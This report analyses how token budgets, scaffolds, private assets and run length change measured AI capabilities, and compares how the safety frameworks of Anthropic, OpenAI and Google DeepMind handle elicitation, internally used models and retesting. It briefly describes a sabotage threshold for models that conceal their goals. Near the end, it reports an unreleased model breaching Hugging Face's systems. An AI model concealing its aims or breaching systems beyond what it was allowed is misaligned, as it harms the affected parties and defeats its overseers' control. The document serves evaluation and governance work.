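Splitting a budget across separate attempts also helps only if each attempt gets enough tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs did better than one once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the total had to reach 9 or 10 million tokens, because a tenth of a smaller budget was too little to make progress. All these gains come from a single simple scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues treat them as a conservative lower bound.

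### Where returns level off

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) seems to point the other way. It found that returns diminish and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, among models from every release period in the data. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

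The method was to collect public scores on four benchmarks, sort them into eight bands by the number of tokens used, and average the ten best scores in each band. The benchmarks cover graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and reasoning over long documents. None tests work in which an agent runs a program, sees it fail and tries something else.

This method mostly compares different models rather than one model with different budgets. A weaker model may use more tokens than a stronger one, which flattens the curve even if both would do better with a larger budget. The analysis also leaves out making repeated attempts and selecting among them, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges.

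The budgets are also far smaller. In one comparison, models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark, which would mean at most about 8,000 tokens per question. AISI allowed 50 million tokens for a single hacking task. AISI's figure includes text that the scaffold resends to the model at each step, so the difference in actual work is smaller than the difference in tokens, but still very large.

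The results therefore don't conflict, and they agree fairly well where they overlap. Without feedback, five of the six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on Humanity's Last Exam levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. A plateau on exam questions is weak evidence of how a model will do in a twenty-hour attack on a network, and progress in a long attack is no reason to expect another million tokens to help a model recall a fact.

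*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on very large inference budgets. The researchers ran four commercial coding agents on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes and speeding up code for graphics chips, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Each problem had a continuous score, so they could track progress throughout a session. They compared the agents with a simple alternative, repeatedly starting from scratch and keeping the best result. If attempts are independent, the best of ten beats another single attempt ten times out of eleven, whatever the task.

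All four agents were still improving at 100 million tokens, but their returns had diminished a great deal. Early on, several improved faster than fresh attempts would have. By the end, all were improving more slowly when the researchers pooled the problems.

Liu and colleagues then divided 100 million tokens between sessions on one of the packing problems. Three sessions did clearly better than one long session or ten short ones. Putting the whole budget into one run can therefore understate a model's ability, just as cutting runs short can. The best division varied with the agent and the task, and a tester can't know it in advance.

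The results may also depend on how testers draw the curve. METR (2026) distinguishes between reading scores off one long run as it proceeds and giving separate runs different budgets. A model told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has an hour. The AISI curves record progress within runs, so their scores at small budgets may not show how the same model would perform if told from the start that its budget was small.

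### AI research

None of these experiments reproduces a developer's own research, but METR came closer with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In July, METR (2026) reported six long runs in which agents tried to improve on the contest's record from March, at a cost of more than $10,000. Earlier models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, because the models had only picked out lucky timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

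METR also estimated the budget above which human experts would be a better investment than agents. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The best agents outperformed people up to a budget of about $3,000, which would pay for little more than a 1% improvement by people. These estimates are rough and concern a single problem that experts had already optimised heavily. They also leave out people and agents working together, which is how researchers at developers use models.

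Experiments on rented chips, not tokens, made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A test for the automated research threshold that raises only the token limit would therefore leave out most of a research budget. METR thinks a better-organised set-up would have cut costs considerably without making the largest improvement much bigger. On this evidence, more spending alone would not have let mid-2026 models replace the people who set the records. Nobody has published a comparable measurement at the scale of a frontier developer's own experiments.

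There is even less evidence on biological weapons. HealthBench is the most relevant of these benchmarks, but it covers patients' health, not troubleshooting a failed virology experiment. A novice also can't easily tell a good protocol from a bad one. Both points suggest a larger budget would help less with biological weapons than with hacking. But Humanity's Last Exam also tests expert knowledge, and scores on it rose by about 12 points. A developer would therefore need to run its own biological tests at several budgets before relying on that guess.

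### Older and newer models

Tests with a small fixed token budget have been underestimating models' hacking ability by a growing margin. For models released over the past year, AISI found that time horizons grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For example, a horizon that doubled every five months with the smaller budget would double roughly every three months with the larger one.

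McFadyen and colleagues looked at where such gains come from. Later models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. They solved those tasks more reliably on five of the benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. With larger budgets, later models therefore tend to solve tasks that the older models couldn't do at all. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally continued to improve. Ruiloba Portilla tested much smaller budgets and similarly found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked rose over time on three of the four benchmarks.

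One possible reason is that some models now keep improving as they use more computing on a task, even well beyond the most they ever used on one in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, considers this a recent development that developers are still learning to exploit. If he is right, the point at which last year's models stopped improving is a poor guide to where the next models will stop.

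The shortfall is growing on some tests but not on others. Newer models gained less than older ones from dividing a budget among separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did slightly worse that way. On HealthBench, there was almost no shortfall for any generation. A test can also become too easy for its budget to matter. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time without the limit. On any fixed set of tasks, the shortfall will first grow as models learn to use long runs and then shrink as the tasks become too easy. AISI keeps the low limit partly because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

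The shortfall returns on harder tasks, which also take a lot of compute to run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* mentions a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software that would have taken an engineer weeks. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time for them. AISI has responded with a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

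## How much do scaffolds, tools and longer runs add?

Most of the budget experiments changed the number of tokens and kept the scaffold the same. Other researchers have tested the same models on the same questions with different scaffolds. Scores changed by between a few percentage points and nearly thirty, and some scaffolds that helped one model made another worse.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. Inference gain comes from using more computing power on a task. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, prompts and scaffolds, and from fine-tuning it for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from giving the model something few people have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. A longer run can involve both inference gain and systems gain,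 because it uses more computing power and needs a scaffold to keep the work on course.

### How a scaffold raises performance

Suppose a model has to make a training program run 10% faster without making the trained model worse. Without a scaffold, it can only read the code, guess which part is slow and return a new version.

A scaffold might first prompt the model for a plan, such as timing each part of a program, changing the slowest and measuring again. The model then makes a tool call by writing a command in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command and adds the output to the next request to the model. The output might show that 40% of the time goes on loading data, which the model could not have determined from the code alone.

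After fifty such steps, the record may no longer fit in the context window. The scaffold therefore needs memory, such as compaction or a file of notes, so that the model doesn't retry an idea that has already failed. It also needs a way to check the work, such as running tests after every change or asking a second copy of the model to review the result.

Several agents can also divide the work. One copy of the model might coordinate three others, giving each a different part of the program to speed up, so that each has only the relevant code in its context window. This saves time if the parts are independent. If two changes work separately but fail together, whoever combines them has to find the problem.

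Checking matters most on long tasks, because small error rates build up. Let s be the chance of getting a step right and n the number of steps, and suppose that any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The model completes the task with probability s^n. If a check catches a share c of the mistakes and allows one more try, the chance of getting each step right rises to:

s + (1 − s) × c × s

With s = 95% and c = 80%, this comes to 98.8%. The success rate rises from 36% to 79% over 20 steps, and from 0.6% to 30% over 100 steps. Real checks do less well than this, because a check that misses a certain kind of mistake will probably miss it every time.

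It is hard to say which of these components matters most. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list mostly the same components in their analysis of scaffolds, but their data were not detailed enough to separate the effect of each.

### One model under several scaffolds

Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared weak and strong elicitation of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for a model to repair. The model scored 33% with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. This result covers only one model from 2024 on one benchmark, so it is a poor guide to the size of the difference today.

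Starace (2026) ran a larger comparison with newer models in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace gave five models 139 of its questions, three times each, under three scaffolds. ReAct, the standard simple scaffold, lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater splits the work between separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan before it can use any tools.

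The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault stopped many of the Anthropic models' runs under the two more structured scaffolds, so the last column shows the results on the harder questions if those runs count as failures.

| Model | Easier questions, faulty runs excluded | Harder questions, faulty runs excluded | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as failures |
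|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, this held for the easier questions but not the harder ones, where Opus, the most capable, gained the most, going from 56% correct with ReAct to 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that, in general, simple tools add less as models improve, while complex systems of agents and tools can add more. But the scaffold made little difference for GPT-5.5, which was also a leading model.

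The 28-point difference isn't purely an effect of the scaffold, because ReAct also had different tools: a web browser where the others had a search tool, and no text editor. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off to save money. A model that reasons at length before acting may do some of the planning itself, which would leave less for a scaffold to add.

### Why the same scaffold can help one model and hinder another

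Gundlach and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes accuracy and cost results, usually for more than one scaffold per benchmark. On one benchmark, switching from a general to a specialised scaffold improved performance and lowered the cost of running every model they could compare. On GAIA, a similar switch helped some models and hurt others.

Some scaffolds may work best with small budgets and others with large ones. Developers may also train a model and its scaffold to fit each other. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, which an outside company can't do. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research from its code. The data aren't enough to determine whether joint training was the reason.

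A more elaborate scaffold can also lower a model's score. In Starace's experiment, Haiku got 22.6% of the easier questions right with planner-then-executor, its worst scaffold. One possible reason is that a weaker model writes a poor plan and then follows it, whereas ReAct lets it change course after each result. Planning first also gave no reliable advantage on questions that came with documents to read, where Starace had expected it to help.

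In some cases on the leaderboard, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of the general one at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in these cases cut the price by as much as roughly two years of progress would.

They also found that price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores, and that adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. This doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models, because better models tend to cost more, so holding price constant removes part of the difference between them. Most of the scaffolds were also specific to one benchmark and may have been tuned to it.

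### Why stable rankings don't settle a threshold

Some evidence suggests that scaffolds change models' scores without changing their ranking. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. A new scaffold made a model's absolute score harder to predict, but the ranking stayed stable. Gundlach and colleagues found stable rankings on one science benchmark but substantial reordering on most of the others. The disagreement may be partly due to the range of models tested, since a scaffold can easily reverse the order of two closely matched models but rarely moves a weak model past a strong one.

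Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its absolute capability, so even perfectly stable rankings would not be enough to decide it. If a framework had set a threshold at 50% on SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 3.5 would have been well below it with weak elicitation and well above it with strong elicitation. Its rank among other models would not have helped the developer decide which result to use.

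Rankings are more useful when a developer argues that a new model is safe because it scores below an older one already judged safe. But if the developer tested the older model with a weak scaffold, any mistake in that judgment carries over to the new model. A better scaffold can also make both judgments out of date without changing the ranking.

Costs can matter as much as scores. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether models could replace its researchers at competitive cost. A scaffold that made the same work a hundred times cheaper could move a model across that threshold even if the model solved no additional problems.

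Gringras (2026), another study that Starace cites, ran six leading models through 62,808 trials on safety benchmarks. It found that scaffolds made little difference when the question format stayed the same. Large effects on agent tasks therefore don't carry over to every kind of test. A biology exam without tools may depend far less on the scaffold than a research project does.

### Private data, code and equipment

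Goemans and colleagues discuss asset gain mostly with governments in mind. A government might hold records of undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on non-public pathogens or a private network for practising attacks. The model's developer doesn't have these assets, so it can't test what the model could do with them.

For automated AI research, by contrast, the developer has the special assets, namely its experiment records, training code and cluster. A model can search the records or train on them, and it can use the cluster to test whether an idea that worked on a small model still works on a large one. Many ideas don't, and a model without access to large experiments can't identify the ones that fail.

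The potential effect is large but poorly measured. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. That is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how much a developer's codebase would add. Goemans and colleagues consider asset gain very hard to estimate because outsiders can't use the assets and each holder has different ones.

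Asset gain is also harder to copy than systems gain. Once somebody knows how to build a good scaffold, others can easily use it. Gundlach and colleagues note that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. Such a leak would help customers catch up on systems gain, but it wouldn't give them a computing cluster.

### Run length and METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how models cope with long tasks is METR's time horizon. Like AISI's, it expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports it at 50% and 80% reliability. The horizon differs from run length. A model with a two-hour horizon may need far less time itself, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

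To estimate the horizon, METR combines the model with a scaffold and makes six attempts at each task. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to t, the time a person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here a reflects the model's general ability and b how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which b log t equals a. At that length, some tasks are easy for the model and others it can't do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

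METR chooses each model's scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, and afterwards checks whether the token limit was high enough. The result measures one model's ability under conditions that METR judged suitable, not how much the scaffold contributed or what would have happened had the agent run for another day. In January, METR (2026) changed both its tasks and its testing software, and most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty of the old ones. So new testing software need not change the results much, although its effect is hard to isolate because the tasks changed too.

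The horizon also leaves out almost all asset gain. METR wants its tasks to be fair to both people and models, so each is self-contained and requires no knowledge of a particular company. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by somebody who knows the project. Even a large gain from access to a developer's private code would not show up on these tasks.

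There is little direct evidence on how much extra time helps, because the published curves mostly vary tokens, not hours. A model can't finish a two-day training run within a ten-hour limit, however many tokens it has left. Time limits could therefore hold models back more in AI research tests than in most hacking or mathematics tests.

### Near the ceiling

METR's original tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of the interval is about six and a half times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly ten months of progress at a recent estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

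A scaffold that doubled the horizon from 16 to 32 hours would leave it inside that interval. Testing both scaffolds on the same tasks could still reveal a difference, because some of the uncertainty would affect both results equally, but there are few long tasks to test them on. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Only 19 tasks were estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once.

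The statistical analysis also matters more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its method had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task time don't represent equal increases in difficulty. For models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder than those that take two minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

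METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Someone forecasting progress can therefore rely on the doubling time, but a developer deciding whether a model has reached a threshold needs the horizon itself.

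### Why research ability is getting harder to measure

In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR updated their evidence on publicly available models and AI research, adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. The rapid growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week.

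Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but how long humans take to complete them is less certain. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on every task would be slow and expensive, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Errors in those estimates lead to errors in the measured time horizon.

Software can't check the answers to tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal mentions signs of progress: METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But there are too few tasks of this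 kind to predict easily how quickly models will improve at them.

This also makes it harder to measure what a scaffold adds. On a coding task, a scaffold can run the tests and send the model back to try again, and an evaluator can compare ten scaffolds automatically. When models choose a research direction, the scaffold has no reliable test to run. If staff have to judge every answer, comparing ten scaffolds takes ten times as much of their time as testing one. Evaluators will therefore tend to know less about elicitation on research tasks, especially the most important ones.

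OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports results from actual work inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

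These rates are low compared with METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons would then be about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google.

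The comparison suggests that test scores can overstate what a model does in real research. It doesn't show that models do worse under internal conditions, because staff assign messier work than METR's tasks and judge the results differently. Naam also had to convert scores on a general index into time horizons, which adds error. The improvement between March and October isn't evidence of better internal conditions either, because OpenAI's models improved over the same months.

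### Do these gains add to those from larger budgets?

Some of a scaffold's effect comes from using more compute. For example, taking the best of several answers counts as a larger budget in one study and as a better scaffold in another. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the specialised scaffolds they studied improved accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens. Adding those gains to the gains from a larger budget would count the same compute twice.

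Structured scaffolds produced some of the largest improvements in accuracy, even though models made fewer tool calls and wrote fewer tokens with them than with ReAct. On GAIA's harder questions, models made an average of 22 tool calls with ReAct, 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 with planner-then-executor. After a tool error, they went on to reach the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. Structure may help models recover from mistakes, but Starace did not establish the cause.

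A scaffold can also make a large budget usable, as compaction does for long runs. Goemans and colleagues note that breakthroughs often come from such combinations. In their example, a hacking agent needs good tools to recognise a vulnerability, and it needs a large budget to search many programs for one.

Suppose a model scores 40% with a plain scaffold and a small budget, 50% with a larger budget alone and 55% with a better scaffold alone. If the gains are independent, the two changes together give 65%. The result will be lower if the better scaffold already makes the extra attempts that a larger budget would allow, and higher if the model needs the better scaffold to use the larger budget. An evaluator has to test all four combinations to measure how the gains combine. McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget within one simple scaffold, and Starace varied the scaffold without testing different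 budgets, so neither study shows this.

### The missing comparison

Almost all these studies tested public models with public scaffolds. None compared the same model in its developer's internal setup and in the setup available to customers. METR did not publish that comparison in its study of Anthropic either.

The large scaffold effects therefore show how far a careless test can understate what both customers and staff can do, not how large the conditions gap is. Any customer could build the scaffolds that produced Opus's 28-point gain on GAIA and the hundredfold savings on the leaderboard. The difference between a developer's best scaffold and the best public one could be much smaller. Claude Code's strong results suggest that at least one developer already gives customers a very good scaffold.

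*The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, compared how individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own workers used Codex, the company's coding agent. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. In June 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens as in November 2025, so researchers had clearly come to give agents far more work. But usage data can't show whether the agents got further on a given task than they would have with a customer's setup.

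Models in the published experiments also had no access to a frontier developer's private code, experiment records or computing cluster. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much better or worse models would do at AI research under the developer's internal conditions than under test conditions.

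## What do safety frameworks and laws say about test conditions?

A developer could measure how much a model's capabilities differ between its internal set-up and a customer's by testing the model in both. Whether the developer must do this depends on the wording of its safety framework and of a few recent laws. The relevant provisions cover whether testers must match what an attacker, a customer or the developer itself could get out of the model (the standard for elicitation), how to treat models that only staff use, and which events prompt a new test.

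The elicitation standard mostly affects the conditions gap, and coverage of internal models mostly affects the model gap. Timing matters for both, because a developer that tests only right before release will learn too late what its staff could already do with the model.

### Whose abilities testers have to match

OpenAI has the most explicit rule on elicitation. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to approximating the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from a model OpenAI is considering deploying. Testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, which would let anyone retrain it, testers should also fine-tune it.

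In some respects these conditions are stronger than a customer's, since ordinary customers can't switch off refusals. But the standard is still what an attacker could do, which is a problem for OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches the higher one, Critical, if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

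Neither threshold has an obvious adversary. The nearest candidate is a rival that steals the weights to speed up its own research, but it wouldn't have OpenAI's experiment records or cluster. Read literally, the elicitation rule therefore points testers towards weaker conditions than the threshold describes. The best available scaffold might well be OpenAI's own, which would narrow the difference. But OpenAI sets no minimum inference budget and does not mention private code or run length.

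Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers try to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that the results also cover systems that people are likely to build with the model. The appropriate augmentations depend on the threat. Tests generally have to be conservative, because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than Google's testers do. But Google doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into machine learning research than it does itself. It may therefore use information about how much it has sped up its own research, in addition to ordinary tests, to judge whether a model is near the research thresholds.

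This is the clearest acceptance of internal conditions in the three frameworks, but Google doesn't commit to measuring anything or list what it would measure. One of its two research thresholds, however, leaves little alternative to measuring under internal conditions. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. Because this describes something that has already happened, no benchmark can establish it and Google could confirm it only afterwards. Any advance warning has to come from Google's "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly lower.

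Google DeepMind also expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". If so, the same weights could be over the threshold at Google and under it at a company with worse internal software. Google uses this point to argue against the most expensive security measures, since stolen weights would be worth less to a thief who lacked the workflows. If workflows make that much difference, they matter as much for testing as for security.

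Anthropic's policy used to set a standard for elicitation but no longer does. The first version, in 2023, contained specific instructions, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. That requirement still applied in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, 3.4, it promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to share what it finds. The policy doesn't specify how much effort testers should put into elicitation or which actors' efforts they should match.

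Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so its policy relies on well-argued cases for safety instead of fixed procedures. That is reasonable given how quickly tests become saturated, but the policy could have briefly stated whose abilities the tests should match without tying the company to any particular test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies as one such element an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. Anthropic's testers may work as hard on elicitation as before, but outsiders have no written standard to hold them to.

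### Thresholds that already refer to the developer

Anthropic's policy has no elicitation rule, but two of its thresholds are hard to judge without evidence from inside the company. One is the research threshold, which depends on whether a model could replace the company's own researchers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5".

This cost limit also implies an inference budget. If a research project takes $20,000 worth of staff time, models that completed it for $100,000 would still count as competitive, so failing a test capped at a few hundred dollars would be weak evidence that models are below the threshold. The limit is far above the budgets in most published tests, including the roughly $10 runs AISI used to measure hacking ability. Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion itself, and it could reasonably object that one expensive success on one project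 wouldn't show that models could replace everybody, although a test with a small budget still can't show that they couldn't.

The sabotage threshold depends even more on where and how a model is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that are moderately able to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic lists it under the heading "capability or usage threshold" and expects it to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies. A model that only answers questions in a chat window would not meet this description, but it could once engineers let it modify training code, even if its capability test scores stayed the same.

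Anthropic also recognises, when discussing safeguards, that staff have different tools from customers. At the research threshold, it recommends that the whole industry prevent malicious employees from using AI to cause a catastrophe, which means accounting for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". It does not make a matching recommendation that developers use those tools when they measure a model's capabilities.

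### Models that only staff use

All three developers cover some internal models, but each sets different conditions.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal model that the company has determined could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Greater biological or chemical risk alone does not bring an internal model into the report. Leaving such models out makes sense if the main worry is a novice with a customer account, who couldn't use an internal model, but it makes less sense if the worry is that someone might steal the model.

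OpenAI's framework covers agents "deployed only internally" if they are significant and represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. OpenAI doesn't define "significant" or "substantial", and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether borderline cases are covered. A modest improvement in an agent that hundreds of researchers use every day might not qualify, even if it affected the company's research more than a larger improvement in an agent that few people used.

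The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ for internal use. At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI specifies only one safeguard, stronger security. At the High level for cybersecurity, it also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. At the Critical level in any category, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model.

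Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment. It sets no such deadline for the first internal use, although it may assess versions of a model at any stage of development. If a model has reached a research threshold, or a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, Google DeepMind reviews the remaining risk before any "high-risk internal deployment". These deployments include staff using the model to automate machine learning research or build internal security infrastructure.

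The internal review takes place only once Google has found that the model reached a threshold, but the only fixed deadline for finding out is the external release. Staff could in principle spend months automating research with a model before the full assessment. Google's shorter checks after each round of post-training (the later training that shapes a finished model's behaviour) reduce this risk, but they rely mainly on general benchmarks and on characteristics such as the model's size. For the misuse thresholds, Google requires no additional safeguards for internal use because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with malicious employees.

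### What prompts a new test

Suppose again that a company judges a model to be below a threshold in January, and its engineers build a better scaffold for it in June. The frameworks would treat this case differently.

Of the three frameworks, only OpenAI's has a trigger that refers to conditions. It covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. The examples given are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant new features, which sound like changes for customers. But since OpenAI counts internal use of significant agents as deployment, a major new internal scaffold would fit the wording too. OpenAI also says it will watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", which leaves the timing to the company.

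Google's triggers for testing depend on new versions of the model. Testers check for material changes in capability after each round of post-training, and repeat the full assessment if a version due for external deployment has gained enough to undermine the earlier judgement. A new scaffold doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't create a new version. Google may test more often if rapid progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. Engineers' experience with the scaffold might be a reason to do so, but the framework doesn't require it to.

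Anthropic once had a rule that would probably have led it to assess the June scaffold within a few months. From October 2024 it carried out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The six-month rule applied even if the company had not trained a larger model. The current policy has no such rule. Risk reports still come at least every six months, but the policy requires an analysis between reports only if a model poses significantly more risk than every model Anthropic has already analysed publicly. A better scaffold for a model in the last report would therefore probably not be assessed until the next one.

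For a new internal model, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risk. If staff begin using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 1 May, the analysis is due by 31 May, three months after the first use.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
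|---|---|---|---|
| Whose abilities elicitation must match | No rule since February 2026; previously "potential adversaries" | "The adversary contemplated by our threat model" | Likely systems in each threat scenario; for AI research, Google "may use" its own progress |
| Models used only internally | Covered if they could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risk than models already covered | Covered if they are "significant agents" that substantially advance the frontier | No fixed test before internal use; review of high-risk uses once a model reaches a research or stealth threshold |
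| What prompts a new test or analysis | A report every 3–6 months; a much more capable public model; 30 days after finding much greater risk from an internal model | A new frontier model or major agent; a significant change in deployment conditions; an unexpectedly large gain from an update | First external deployment; a later version with material gains that undermine the earlier judgement |

### OpenAI's planned rewrite

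OpenAI's column in the table may soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and another unreleased model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Both problems arose before release, the stage for which a framework built around deployment gives the least guidance.

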